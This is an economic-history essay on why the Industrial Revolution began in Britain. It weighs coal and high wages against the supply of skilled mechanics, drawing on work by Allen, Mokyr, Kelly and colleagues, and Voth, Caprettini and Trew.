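The working paper attributes around 60 per cent of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technology. This figure is less reliable than the paper's evidence of a change after 1750. It comes from subtracting the estimated benefit of coal from each city's population and adding up what remains. If coal mostly attracted people who would otherwise have lived in another city, this method exaggerates the total effect. The figure also depends on an arbitrary scale, which represents a Europe without coal as one where every city is 10,000 kilometres from a coalfield. A less extreme comparison would produce a smaller percentage.

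These results are compatible with Kelly and colleagues' finding that distance from coal does little to explain where the English textile industry grew. The European study covers all city growth, including growth from ironmaking, and runs to 1900, when nearly all British industrial power came from steam. Fernihough and O'Rourke take no position on what caused the new technology.

### What coal can explain in each account

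Cheap coal makes the factor-price account convincing for Newcomen's engine and coke smelting, but gives it little support in cotton. The spinning jenny burned no fuel and the first mills ran on water power, so Allen's explanation of spinning has to rely on wages and the price of machines, where his evidence is weaker. Coal also helps to explain why growth lasted, since by the mid-nineteenth century British industry could not have expanded so far on water power and wood alone.

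In the skill account, coal matters much earlier. If cheap heat drew British workers into metal trades, and those trades trained mechanics, the supply of mechanics partly depended on a factor price. Allen puts more stress on high wages, which this argument does not require. Kelly and colleagues also credit middle-class demand, and weak guilds that let growing trades take on apprentices quickly.

The decline of the West of England's cloth industry suggests that fuel prices could still matter after they had changed. By the Industrial Revolution, coal cost about as much there as in West Yorkshire. But the region had no large coalfield nearby, and its ironmakers had long sent their charcoal iron to Birmingham for others to work. When its clothiers needed people to build machines, they could not find enough mechanics.

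## What did British mechanics do that others could not?

A clothier who wanted a spinning machine needed people to make and assemble the parts, install the machine and mend it when it broke. Meisenzahl and Mokyr call this ability competence. They define a competent mechanic as one who could follow a design accurately, fill in whatever the instructions left out, and adapt the machine to the place where it would run.

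Workmen made each machine to order, mostly with files and chisels, so a part from one machine might not fit another. The amount by which a part can differ from its intended size and still work is its tolerance. When many parts have to fit, a small difference in workmanship has a large effect. If each part has a probability p of being right, the chance that all n parts are right is

*pⁿ.*

The table uses made-up numbers to compare two workshops.

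| Share of parts that are right | Chance that all 5 parts are right | Chance that all 50 parts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 8 per cent |

A mechanic who found a bad part would have filed it down or made another, so a bad part seldom ruined the machine. But finding bad parts took time, and the worse workshop would have had five times as many to find. The difference hardly matters for a simple machine, so Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda can accept that any competent carpenter could build a jenny and still hold that the later machines needed unusual skill.

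### Newcomen and Watt in Birmingham

Thomas Newcomen had the idea for his engine in the south-west of England before 1710, but he could not get it to pump a mine. The scientist John Desaguliers wrote in 1744 that Newcomen succeeded near Birmingham in about 1712, with the help of "so many admirable and ingenious workmen". They showed him how to make the pump's valves and its buckets, the moving pistons that lifted the water. His difficulty had apparently been with the pump rather than the steam cylinder, which was the new part of the machine.

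Kelly and colleagues cite this as early evidence for the skill account. However, Newcomen had also moved to a coalfield, and Allen could reasonably reply that Newcomen went there for the customers. Desaguliers credits the workmen, but he was writing thirty years later.

James Watt built his first experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, with a flimsy cylinder that fitted the piston badly and let steam escape. A Newcomen engine could work with a rough cylinder because a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gap. Watt's design depended on keeping the cylinder hot, so he could not seal the gap with cold water. He told his partner John Roebuck that the main obstacle to building engines was "always smith-work".

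In 1774 Watt moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham, and the ironmaster John Wilkinson supplied cylinders bored accurately enough for the engine to work. Other parts needed good workmanship too. Bad castings were the most common reason early Watt engines performed poorly. The most intricate part was the gear that opened and closed the valves, but it gave Watt little trouble because he had trained as an instrument maker and could call on watchmakers. Boilers remained a weakness until the mid-nineteenth century. Workmen riveted them together from small iron plates and often had to plug the leaks with oatmeal or dung.

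Watt's employees also improved the engine and the ways of measuring it. John Southern, for instance, invented a diagram that recorded what happened inside the cylinder as a curve. Engineers could use the curve to calculate how much work the engine did in each cycle.

Both stories compare Birmingham with other parts of Britain. Watt could not get a good cylinder in Scotland, although he knew some of the best scientists in the country, and Newcomen could not get a good pump in the south-west. If the problem was a lack of skill, then skill was concentrated in a few districts with many metal trades, and most of Britain had no more of it than France.

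### Arkwright's frame and Crompton's mule

Richard Arkwright, who had trained as a wigmaker, depended on others to build his water frame. He and John Kay, a local watchmaker, asked Peter Atherton, an instrument maker in Warrington, for help. Atherton lent them a smith and watch-tool maker to make the heavier parts, and Kay made the clockwork. The rollers, spindles and flyers (rotating arms that twisted the yarn and wound it up) had to be made very accurately.

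John Kennedy, a leading Manchester cotton spinner, recalled in 1815 that the water frame had created a demand for "a higher class of mechanics", such as clockmakers and instrument makers. From the 1770s employers advertised in newspapers for smiths, watchmakers and toolmakers. Insurers divided the machinery of a cotton mill into "millwright's work", which supplied the power, and "clockmaker's work", which did the spinning. A 1799 policy for one mill valued the millwright's work at £350 and the clockmaker's work at £950.

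Samuel Crompton had taught himself what mechanics he knew, and his first mule was a small wooden machine with 20 to 30 spindles. Henry Stones, a mechanic from Horwich in Lancashire, improved it and built it in iron. Within a few years, water-powered mules had as many as 400 spindles. Crompton's idea was essential, but most of this increase came from other people's work.

The name "clockmaker's work" may exaggerate what clockmakers contributed. Brass gears wore out quickly and were soon replaced by cast-iron ones, so iron founders and makers of large clocks took over much of the work, followed by specialist machine builders. The historian Gillian Cookson, who studied the later mechanization of the Yorkshire wool industry, is cautious about clockmaking's role, though she agrees that gears were central to machines like Arkwright's.

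Arkwright needed only Kay and whichever workmen Atherton lent them to start building his first machine, and Paris could surely have supplied as many good craftsmen. The number of mechanics mattered more later, when hundreds of mills needed machines and people to keep them running. The skill account is therefore more convincing about why the water frame spread and improved in Britain than about why Arkwright built the first one there.

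### What happened to French inventions

More than half of the world's major inventions between 1750 and 1825 came from outside Britain, according to a count cited by Mokyr that puts Britain's share at about 44 per cent. French engineers were also ahead of the British in theory. Gaspard de Prony's 1790 textbook on machinery had a better chapter on steam engines than anything available in English.

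Around 1750 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest, a sliding carriage that holds the cutting tool so that the accuracy of the cut no longer depends on a steady hand. Henry Maudslay made one in England about forty years later. Another Frenchman, Senot, whose first name is unknown, devised a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay's of 1797. Kelly and colleagues point out that nobody in France developed either lathe further. Maudslay built a prosperous business and trained some of the best engineers of the next generation.

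They attribute this to a lack of mechanics, but it could also reflect a lack of customers. An accurate lathe is most valuable to someone who makes a lot of machinery, and France had few cotton mills to order machinery. Mokyr himself observes that talented French mechanics spent much of their effort on expensive ornaments for the nobility, which suggests that such work paid better. Vaucanson also designed a loom controlled by punched cards. In the early nineteenth century, Joseph-Marie Jacquard made that idea succeed in Lyon, where a large silk industry could use it. The lathes therefore fit Allen's account about as well as Mokyr's.

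Steel is harder for Allen to explain. In 1740 the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman found a way to make high-quality steel by melting it in clay crucibles. He tried to keep the process secret, but his competitors in Sheffield soon copied it. French producers could not make steel of consistent quality, despite strong government encouragement. French files were poor too, so France had to import British ones. Throughout the century, French governments worried about depending on a rival and paid for repeated failed attempts to make their own.

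In this case the customers clearly existed, since France was already buying British steel. Expensive fuel might explain why French steel cost more, but it is a weaker explanation of why the steel was bad. French makers may have had worse iron or clay. Even so, the bad steel is stronger evidence of a skill shortage than the neglected lathes are.

### Why the skill had to travel with people

Huntsman's neighbours probably succeeded where the French failed because many people in Sheffield already worked with steel. A furnace had to stay at a high, even temperature for days, and the men who managed it could not fully explain how. The historian J. R. Harris called such skills "unanalysable pieces of expertise". Puddlers, who stirred the molten iron in Cort's process, also learned by doing and had a reputation for saying little.

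Fitting also had to be learned by practice, since a drawing could give the diameter of a rod but not show how to file it straight. The men who assembled Boulton and Watt's engines had served long apprenticeships, and others specialized in filing and finishing the pistons and rods.

Foreigners who wanted these skills therefore recruited the people who had them. John Holker made his career in France by bringing skilled Lancashire workmen to the new cotton industry in Rouen, and part of his job as inspector general was to find more. Michael Alcock modernized the ironworks at Saint-Étienne in the 1760s with men his wife had recruited in England. William Wilkinson, John Wilkinson's brother, received 60,000 livres a year to set up cannon foundries and blast furnaces in France. At the French wage that Allen uses, this exceeded what 500 women would have earned by spinning full-time.

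British law prohibited skilled workmen from emigrating until 1824, but many left anyway. William Cockerill and his sons set up the most successful machine-making business in continental Europe at Verviers in Belgium. As late as 1840, most of the directors and foremen in the cotton mills around Vienna were English or Scottish.

Wilkinson's salary shows that the French thought his skill was scarce and valuable, but skill may not have been all they lacked, since the coke ironworks at Le Creusot failed at first despite his advice. The cotton mills are better evidence for the skill account, because their owners kept paying for British foremen long after the machines had reached the Continent.

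### The 759 mechanics

Most mechanics left no record of their lives. Meisenzahl and Mokyr searched biographical dictionaries and histories of particular industries for those who did, and found 759 people born between 1660 and 1830. All were men except Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr divide the work of innovation among major inventors, who made the great breakthroughs; tweakers, who improved existing inventions and fixed their faults; and implementers, who built, installed, ran and maintained the machines but did not necessarily invent anything. They concentrate on the tweakers. Some people did all three kinds of work, and Meisenzahl and Mokyr do not count how many of the 759 people in their study belong in each group.

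About two-thirds of those whose training Meisenzahl and Mokyr could trace had served an apprenticeship, and about a quarter had been to university. The share of apprentices stayed much the same among those born after 1800, although Parliament stopped requiring apprenticeships in 1814. Skills often passed from one generation to the next. Joseph Bramah, for example, trained Maudslay, who trained James Nasmyth.

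Two in five of the 759 never took out a patent. Patents were expensive and hard to defend, so many relied on secrecy, being first to sell a better product, or a reputation that brought in customers. A history of invention based only on patents would therefore miss much of their work.

The sample is good evidence of how British improvers learned and made a living, but it cannot show that Britain had more of them than France did, because it includes no Continental mechanics for comparison. It is also limited to people who had made some improvement, so it leaves out those who only built and maintained machines, whom Meisenzahl and Mokyr regard as perhaps the least recognized of Britain's advantages. Nobody knows how many such people there were. Meisenzahl and Mokyr estimated the whole skilled group at 3 to 5 per cent of the labour force, while Mokyr later guessed 2 per cent.

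Cotton, the industry with the most famous new machines, fits the argument least well. Meisenzahl and Mokyr found no record of training for about 80 per cent of the 193 people in their sample who worked in textiles. They conclude that education of every kind mattered least in this industry, and that its machines required "different but not necessarily sophisticated mechanical skills". Mokyr, writing later with Kelly and Ó Gráda, takes almost the opposite view of the water frame and the mule. Both views could be right if it took little training to think of an improvement to a spinning machine but a lot to make the parts. Henry Houldsworth, for example, had trained as a grocer and invented a new gear for power looms, but he would still have needed somebody to cut the gear.

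### Allen's answer: the jenny

Allen uses the jenny to argue that invention did not require rare ability. James Hargreaves was an illiterate hand-loom weaver from a poor part of Lancashire. He had tried to spin on several wheels at once by holding all the threads in one hand, but the horizontal spindles made this impossible. According to a story that Allen thinks may be apocryphal, Hargreaves then saw a wheel that had fallen on its side and was still turning, with its spindle pointing upwards. He realized he could draw out and twist many threads at once on a row of upright spindles.

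Allen writes that the jenny "was not rocket science". The hard part was getting its dimensions right and making each movement follow the last. One important detail was a wire that spread the yarn evenly along the spindle. Hargreaves spent several years on this kind of work. Others then replaced the treadle with a simpler hand-operated device and increased the number of spindles from 12 to 24 and eventually to 80 or more, all without taking out patents.

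Allen was arguing against Mokyr's earlier Enlightenment theory, which credited a few thousand people, mainly from the upper classes. Hargreaves is a good counterexample to that theory but not to the later one about mechanics. Mokyr now includes him in a list of artisans who made important inventions. Allen wonders whether England had many humble inventors like Hargreaves, who had earlier made simple devices for combing cotton. If it did, Allen's example gives the skill account some support.

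The spinning jenny needed no scarce skill, but the steam engine did. Allen is probably right that most invention is long, expensive development work rather than genius. In Watt's case, though, much of that work was skilled metalworking by other people, and he made little progress until he found them.

### Were mechanics scarce in Britain too?

British employers often complained that they lacked good mechanics, which is odd if Britain had so many. Even in Birmingham, Watt grumbled about "villainous bad workmanship". In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that high wages in the cotton trade had drawn away many of London's best clockmakers and instrument makers. That year Boulton begged Rennie to lend him one man for nine days. Rennie refused because Danish and American recruiters had taken some of his best workmen, and he had to promote "men scarcely fit to be hindmen" to foreman.

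Boulton and Watt lost millwrights in the same way. Their engines were often unreliable and delivered late, and they offered no service after the sale. Richard Hills, a historian of steam power in the cotton industry, concludes that before 1790 the results of using an engine were unpredictable and depended more on the millwright's experience than on settled principles.

These complaints are consistent with the skill account. A shortage means that employers want more workers than they can get at the current wage, which can happen even in a country with many such workers. By 1791 demand for machinery had been growing fast for twenty years. Danes and Americans came to London to poach mechanics, which is more informative than the complaints because it suggests that mechanics were even harder to find in their own countries. This fits the evidence that mechanics were relatively cheap in Britain.

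Boulton and Watt responded to the shortage by reducing the skill they needed. They standardized engine sizes, kept spare parts in stock, and divided the work into specialized jobs along a production line. Richard Roberts later invented a self-acting mule that replaced highly skilled spinners in the cotton mills, reportedly because they had bargained so hard over pay. According to Mokyr, inventors built the ingenuity into the design, which made machines easier to run and maintain.

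This looks very much like induced innovation, with skill as the expensive input. The two accounts therefore overlap even here, since the price of skilled labour influenced which machines people designed. It also means the need for skill shifted from operating machines to designing and building them.

### Did the machines create the mechanics?

The most serious objection to the skill account is that industrialization may have created the supply of skilled mechanics, rather than the reverse. Engine builders and mill owners paid mechanics well, so more boys would have learned the trade. Kelly and colleagues accept that this happened. By the 1820s, for instance, Manchester's demand for cast-iron textile machinery had made it the world centre of machine-tool development. But they deny that demand for mechanics explains where the first ones came from.

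*Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution*, by de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, compares English counties to measure the effect of machines on skill. It counts the steam engines installed in each county by 1800 (2,207 in total) and uses baptism registers from 1813–20 to classify the jobs of 2.6 million men. Because engines might have gone to counties that already had skilled workers, the study predicts the number of engines in each county from its share of Carboniferous rock, much as Fernihough and O'Rourke used the same rock in their study of cities.

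The table shows the estimated effect of going from no engines to 0.44 per 1,000 people, the level in the West Riding of Yorkshire.

| Type of work | Average share of men | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 42 per cent | −13 percentage points |
| Mechanical, solving new problems | 5 per cent | +1.6 percentage points |
| Mechanical, routine | 10 per cent | +3.4 percentage points |

In both kinds of mechanical work, the increase is about a third of the average share. The fall in unskilled work is weaker evidence about mechanics, because the classification counts labourers as unskilled and weavers as lower-skilled. A farm labourer who became a weaver would reduce the unskilled share without adding to the supply of people who could build an engine. De Pleijt and colleagues think that many men did move from farms to factories. They also find that steam engines reduced the number of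 primary schools per person, which supports Mokyr's view that mechanics learned at work rather than at school.

De Pleijt and colleagues assume that coal-bearing rock affected skills only through steam engines. Kelly and colleagues reject this assumption because they believe that trades using coal for heat had been training metalworkers for centuries. If they are right, the estimates attribute to steam engines some mechanics whom these older trades had produced. De Pleijt and colleagues partly answer this objection by finding that counties with more of this rock did not have significantly more apprentices per person in 1711–15. But a county with an average number of apprentices overall could still have had unusually many in the metal trades. The study also has only 42 observations, so it could easily miss a moderate difference.

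Other evidence suggests that Britain had good mechanics before it had factories. A Swiss visitor, César de Saussure, wrote in 1727 that English workmen were renowned everywhere and good at perfecting what the French and Germans had invented. The real price of English watches fell by an average of 1.3 per cent a year between 1685 and 1810, or about 80 per cent in total, as watchmakers divided up the work and became better at it. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) argues that the supply of wrights, the craftsmen who built mills and other machinery, was already important in the first half of the eighteenth century and had its roots in the medieval economy.

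Demand still strongly influenced who learned these trades. In a study cited by Meisenzahl and Mokyr, the economic historian Karine van der Beek found that between 1710 and 1772 the number of apprentices in machine-building and precision trades grew in the industrializing Midlands, where employers most wanted them. Yet the fees that masters charged to teach the most skilled trades did not rise in the long run relative to fees for other trades, so the supply of training evidently kept up with demand.

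Britain could keep up with demand for mechanics partly because it already had plenty of masters. Suppose that each master trains one apprentice every seven years, the traditional term, and that nobody retires. The number of mechanics then doubles every seven years. If one country starts with 100 mechanics and another with 1,000, the first will take about 23 years to reach 1,000, even if demand is equally strong in both. Hiring British masters could shorten the delay, but each could teach only a few people at a time.

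## Did machines spread where labour was dear or where mechanics were plentiful?

Britain and France differed in wages, coal, mechanics, laws, taxes and much else, so comparing the two countries cannot easily show which difference mattered. Places within England had the same laws and government, and there are many more of them to compare. Two groups of economists have compared such places to test the two accounts, and their findings about labour seem to conflict. Kelly and colleagues find that the textile industry grew in counties where labour was cheap and mechanics were plentiful. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (*Fighting for Growth*, 2026) find that farmers adopted more labour-saving machines where the army and navy had taken more of the men.

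### The textile industry moves north

Gloucestershire dominated the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but failed to mechanize, and by 1851 the factories of West Yorkshire had taken over. This was part of a wider reversal. In the 1760s wages were higher in the south than in the north. By the 1830s wages had risen by 80 to 90 per cent in the industrializing counties but by only 15 to 25 per cent in the farming ones. Northern counties had moved from the worst-paid quarter to the best-paid, and Lancashire's population had more than quadrupled.

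Kelly and colleagues begin their explanation with transport. England had 1,400 miles of navigable river by 1760 and added 2,600 miles of canal by 1830, while road freight charges fell by about 40 per cent between 1750 and 1820. Each region could now concentrate on what it did best.

The model has two regions, North and South, which both grow food and make goods. Unskilled workers can do either job, but land is used only in farming and artisans work only in manufacturing. The North has worse soil and more artisans. When transport gets cheaper, the North buys food from the South and its workers leave farming for manufacturing. Each northern artisan then has more people to work with and earns more, so parents have more reason to apprentice their sons. Making nails or coarse cloth teaches people little, but watchmaking, toolmaking and iron founding teach skills useful for building machines.

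In the mathematical version, technology improves according to

*Aₜ/Aₜ₋₁ = (F/Aₜ₋₁)ᵃ × (Sₜ₋₁)ᵇ.*

A is the technology in use, F is the best technology that existing knowledge allows, S is the skill of the artisans, and a and b are positive numbers. Progress is faster when the technology in use is further behind the best possible and when artisans are more skilled. Skill also grows with output, because people learn by doing, so skill and technology can keep raising each other. If this feedback is strong, an industry can stay stuck for decades while transport slowly improves, and then change quite suddenly. But if F is too low, no amount of skill will produce this change. Kelly and colleagues point out that Indian and Chinese craftsmen made textiles and ceramics that Europeans envied, yet neither country had an industrial revolution.

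In this model, a larger supply of unskilled workers raises output, which leads to more learning and faster progress. Allen argues, by contrast, that cheap labour gives employers less reason to mechanize.

### Counting old mechanics

Nobody recorded how many mechanics each county had before the first cotton mills. Kelly and colleagues therefore again measured skill by the share of mechanics and toolmakers among men in their sixties in 1851, who had trained around the 1790s.

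They then looked at how well this measure predicts the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. They also included the wages of farm labourers in the 1760s and the size of the markets nearby. Leaving out some minor terms, their estimate is

*log T = constant + 2.0 × log S − 6.1 × log W + 0.8 × log M,*

where T is the share of men in textiles, S the share of mechanics, W the farm wage and M the size of nearby markets. Because everything is in logarithms, the numbers are elasticities, which give the percentage change in T that goes with a 1 per cent change in each of the others. A county with 10 per cent more mechanics than another had about 21 per cent more of its men in textiles, other things equal. A county with wages 10 per cent higher had about 44 per cent fewer.

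The table gives the elasticities, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows come from a second method intended to isolate the effect of skill.

| | Textile employment in 1831 | Textile employment in 1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, 1790s | 2.0 (0.5) | 1.7 (0.4) |
| Farm wage, 1760s | −6.1 (1.9) | −4.5 (1.5) |
| Nearby markets, 1750 | 0.8 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.2) |
| Mechanics, second method | 3.2 (1.2) | 2.5 (1.0) |
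| Farm wage, second method | −5.2 (2.6) | −3.7 (2.0) |

These figures come from the 2020 working paper. In the published 2023 article, Kelly and colleagues again conclude that industry grew where wages were low and mechanical skills were high. *The Last Crusade*, a Progress Forum essay about the article, reports that skill, wages and markets together explain about 70 per cent of the variation between counties in 1831, which matches the working paper. For 1851 the essay gives over 80 per cent, against the working paper's 66 per cent, so the published estimates differ for at least that year.

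Literacy, the number of banks, lawyers or booksellers, water power and distance from coal add little to the prediction. Factory owners who wanted to replace expensive workers with machines would have needed credit, but country banks were concentrated in the old manufacturing areas of the south, which declined. Kelly and colleagues also tried to predict employment in food processing, clothing, shoemaking and woodworking, which had hardly mechanized by 1851. The number of mechanics made no clear difference to employment in any of these trades. This is evidence that the measure of skill does not simply pick out counties with a lot of manufacturing of every kind.

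Still, the estimates use only 41 counties. The fullest version includes eleven explanatory variables, and each version in effect removes one county, either Shropshire or Staffordshire, by giving it its own adjustment. Even in the simpler version, the wage elasticity could plausibly be anything from about −2 to −10.

The estimates are also based on a small number of mechanics. Mokyr (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, counts 2,680 mechanics and 1,539 toolmakers among the more than 700,000 men over 60 in England and Wales in 1851. That averages about 100 per English county, and a small county such as Rutland may have had only a handful.

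A bigger problem is that the census recorded the job a man had in his sixties, which was not always the trade he had learned as a boy. A Lancashire blacksmith's apprentice who moved into machine-building in 1815 would count as a mechanic trained in the 1790s, although the growth of the cotton industry had made him one. Kelly and colleagues also counted watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths, whose trades were much older than the cotton mills, and found that the numbers of these craftsmen did little to predict textile employment. They suggest that these trades had trained men who later became toolmakers or machine builders. That may be right, but the result still depends on toolmakers and machine builders, the two occupations that a growing textile industry was most likely to create.

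### Which came first, the mills or the mechanics?

Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, about a generation before the men in the sample began their apprenticeships, so the mills may have produced the mechanics. To deal with this, Kelly and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that should affect the number of mechanics in a county but have no other connection with its textile industry.

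They chose the fee that parents paid to apprentice a boy to a watchmaker between 1750 and 1780. Where the metal trades had many masters, competition for apprentices kept fees low. Counties with fees 10 per cent lower had about 8 per cent more mechanics a generation later. The second method in the table predicts the number of mechanics in each county from its fees and uses only that prediction, so mechanics who appeared because of the later cotton boom should not affect the result.

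*The Last Crusade* objects that the fee is another measure of the same thing. If a growing export trade attracted both masters and textile merchants to a county, low fees would predict a large textile industry even if the masters contributed nothing to it. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argue similarly that the Atlantic trade, especially in slaves and cotton, created much of the demand for skilled artisans around ports such as Liverpool. The county study does not test this, because its measure of nearby markets counts only English customers.

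The fees are also an imperfect guide to skill. They come from the records of the London Watchmakers' Company, which omit about half of English watchmakers and about 80 per cent of those in Lancashire, the most important county in the study. On their own, the fees predict the number of mechanics only moderately well. The estimated effect is 2.7 times its standard error, equivalent to an F-statistic of about 7, while economists usually want at least 10.

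*The Last Crusade* treats it as odd that the instrument raises the skill elasticity by about half, since removing the mills' own effect on the number of mechanics should lower it. One possible reason is that old men's jobs are a poor measure of skill fifty years earlier. Such measurement error pushes the estimate made without the instrument towards zero, and an instrument can correct for it. But the difference between the two estimates is small compared with their standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

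*Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* shows that British apprenticeship easily kept up with demand, and Mokyr adds that the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers did not widen. This makes the timing more worrying, because if masters could train more mechanics so readily, twenty-five years was plenty of time for the cotton counties to acquire theirs.

A study of millwrights avoids this problem by using evidence from a much earlier period. A medieval watermill needed someone to build and repair its wheel, shafts and gears, and that person could train others. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid look at places that had adopted watermills in the Middle Ages and find that mills and skilled wrights together determined where English industry was located from the late thirteenth century until just before the Industrial Revolution. Cotton factories did not yet exist,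 so they cannot have caused this pattern.

*The Wheels of Change* shows that mechanical skill could stay in a district for centuries. It is harder to tell how much the skill mattered on its own, because a place with an old watermill also had a good stream and often a dam, which would have attracted industry even if all the wrights had moved away. The study also ends before the main textile machines arrived, so it explains where the older industries were rather than which of them mechanized.

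The location of inventions gives some further support. Kelly and colleagues cite a list of major inventions in which 7 of the 11 from 1700 to 1750 came from Birmingham, Manchester or Yorkshire, as did 19 of the 35 from the next half-century. Inventors were therefore already concentrated in and around the metalworking districts before the cotton boom. Eleven is a small number, however, and most of these districts also had coal.

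The case that skill helped determine where the textile industry grew seems fairly good. The estimate that 10 per cent more mechanics led to about 20 per cent more textile employment is much less certain, since some of those mechanics were probably there because of the mills.

### Do low wages in the north refute Allen?

Kelly and colleagues write that the wage elasticity "helps put to rest" theories that attribute the Industrial Revolution to high wages. This claim is too strong, for three reasons.

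The wages are for male farm labourers, but the first cotton machines replaced women's work. Kelly and colleagues reasonably argue that farm labourers earned about as much as other unskilled men nearby, but women's pay could follow a different pattern. The few spinning wages that Humphries and Schneider found for north-west England were above the average for their whole sample, so counties with low farm wages did not necessarily have low spinning wages.

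Farm wages were lowest where the soil was poor, and the correlation between a county's wages and the age of its rock is 0.7. In such places many families already spun or wove at home because farming did not provide enough work. A merchant who set up a mill there would have found people who knew the trade and were used to working for wages. The elasticity of −6 may partly measure that advantage.

The main difficulty is that differences between English counties may have little to do with differences between countries. *The Last Crusade* makes this point about coal. If coal cost roughly the same across much of England, it could not explain why one English county industrialized before another, but it could still explain why England industrialized before France. Likewise, labour might have been dearer relative to machines in every English county than in France, even though the mills went to the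 English counties where labour was cheaper.

The skill account has the same gap, because evidence that mechanics mattered within England does not show that England had more of them than France. Mokyr tries to fill this gap by arguing that a small rise in average skill produces a much larger rise in the number of highly skilled people. Suppose skill follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If better food and training raise the average by 1 per cent, the number of people more than four standard deviations above the old average rises by about 50 per cent. Such people are extremely rare, but the number above the old cutoff for the top 2 per cent, roughly the share of elite artisans in the labour force, also rises by about 27 per cent.

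A small advantage in the average worker's skill could have given Britain many more first-rate mechanics. Whether it did depends on assumptions that nobody can check, such as the shape of the skill distribution and an equal spread of skill in both countries. The argument also gives Allen's case a little support, since high wages were part of the reason British workers ate better.

Mokyr also describes a study by Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger that compares Britain and France, using patents to trace how progress in one technology helped others. The links between technologies looked similar in both countries, but British inventors worked more on machinery, iron, coal, shipbuilding and other technologies whose progress helped many others. This could explain why British invention led to more invention. The study does not explain why the British chose those fields, and both cheap coal and plentiful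 mechanics are plausible reasons.

### When the army and navy took the men

A high wage can reflect scarce labour, productive workers or good soil. A better test would take workers away from some places and not others, for reasons unrelated to the local economy. Britain's wars against France from 1793 to 1815 came close to this. The navy grew from about 16,000 men to about 160,000, and more than a tenth of the male population served in the armed forces.

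Caprettini, Trew and Voth's study of these wars, which they list as forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, concentrates on farming because there were farms almost everywhere, while factories were confined to a few districts. Threshing, which means beating the grain out of the harvested stalks, took up about half the work on English farms between November and March. The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in the late eighteenth century. At first it was expensive and unreliable, and farmers used it mainly in the north of England, where farm wages were by then higher. According to a reply from Burnham in Buckinghamshire to an official inquiry in 1832, the machine did in two months the work that had taken the men ten.

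Voth, Caprettini and Trew describe their data most fully in the 2022 version of their paper. They divided England and Wales into about 2,600 cells of equal size. To measure recruitment, they used muster rolls, the lists of men in each regiment or ship, and traced about 15,000 soldiers and 30,000 sailors to the places they came from. To find machines, they read newspaper advertisements from 1790 to 1830 for farms to be sold or let, because these often listed the farm's equipment.

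Of the 4,875 machines they found, 3,878 replaced work that people had been doing by hand. These included threshing machines and horse-drawn rakes. The other 997 did jobs that farmers had seldom done before, such as cutting turnips or crushing oilcake to feed animals. If farmers bought machines because labour was scarce, recruitment should have increased the first kind and not the second.

Places that supplied more recruits adopted more labour-saving machines, even after Voth and colleagues controlled for population, wheat-growing land, banks, the number of farm advertisements and many other factors. With the same controls, recruitment had no clear effect on other machines. This comparison makes several rival explanations less likely. Richer farmers or better newspaper coverage, for example, should have increased the number of turnip cutters as well as threshing machines. The pattern is not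 perfect, since army recruitment was also associated with somewhat more of these other machines, but the effect was only a third as large.

Contemporaries noticed the connection too. According to an 1812 survey of farming in Dorset, farmers were putting up threshing machines mainly because of "a scarcity of labourers", which was expected to be worst near the sea in wartime. A similar survey of the North Riding of Yorkshire in 1800 reported that wages had risen by 20 to 25 per cent because of the army and navy.

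### Why the depth of the sea matters

Mechanization may still have increased recruitment. If threshing machines put labourers out of work, some would have joined the army. Voth and colleagues therefore used a feature of the seabed that affected recruitment but not farming.

Navy captains had to find their own crews. Many sent armed parties ashore, known as press gangs, to force men into service, and at least half of the sailors in the sample were serving against their will. The largest warships needed about 15 metres of water to anchor, so their boats had only a short way to go where the sea was deep close to shore, but could hardly reach the coast where it was shallow for miles. For places within 15 kilometres of the sea, Voth and colleagues used distance from deep water to predict how many men the navy took, after allowing for distance from the coast.

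Smithdon and Clackclose, two districts of Norfolk about 32 kilometres apart, show how this works. Each had about 1,000 people, most of whom worked on the land. The navy recruited in Smithdon, which was 2.4 kilometres from deep water, but not in Clackclose, which was 39 kilometres from it. The advertisements mention 14 labour-saving machines in Smithdon and 7 in Clackclose.

Across all the coastal places, a doubling of recruitment led to about one extra machine, as Caprettini reports in *Where have all the workers gone?*, a summary of the research. This is a large effect, since the advertisements contain only about 1.5 labour-saving machines per cell nationally. The advertisements cover only farms that were being sold or let, so the true number of machines must have been higher.

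The method works only if deep water affected farmers' choice of machines solely through naval recruitment. Several checks support this. Distance from deep water predicts naval recruitment but not army recruitment, and the location of naval ports but not of the main commercial ones. Distance from water 5 or 25 metres deep does not predict the location of naval ports, which fits the depth large warships needed. Farmers near the fleet who sold it food may have had more money to spend on machinery, but then they should have bought more fodder machines too, and naval recruitment did not increase adoption of those.

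The measured loss of men was small, however. A doubling of recruitment raised the number of women per man by only about 1 percentage point in 1811, which seems too little to make a farmer buy a threshing machine. The muster rolls cover only a sample of the men and probably understate how much places differed, but the small effect is still a reason not to take the figure of one extra machine too literally.

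### What the war can tell us about cotton

The recruitment study is the best evidence so far that scarce labour led people in industrializing England to use labour-saving machines. It supports the part of Allen's account that economists already found easiest to believe, that prices affect adoption. Voth and colleagues chose to study adoption because a machine raises productivity only when people use it. The machines in their study existed before the shortage, and the jenny, the water frame, the mule and Watt's engine were all invented before the wars began in 1793.

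There is also some evidence that shortages changed what British inventors worked on. Voth and colleagues cite a study by the economist Walker Hanlon, which found that when the American Civil War cut off much of Britain's supply of American cotton in the 1860s, inventors designed more machines for cotton from elsewhere. But by then Britain already had an enormous cotton industry and thousands of engineers. Another study they cite, on nineteenth-century France, finds that labour shortages had mixed effects on the adoption of machines.

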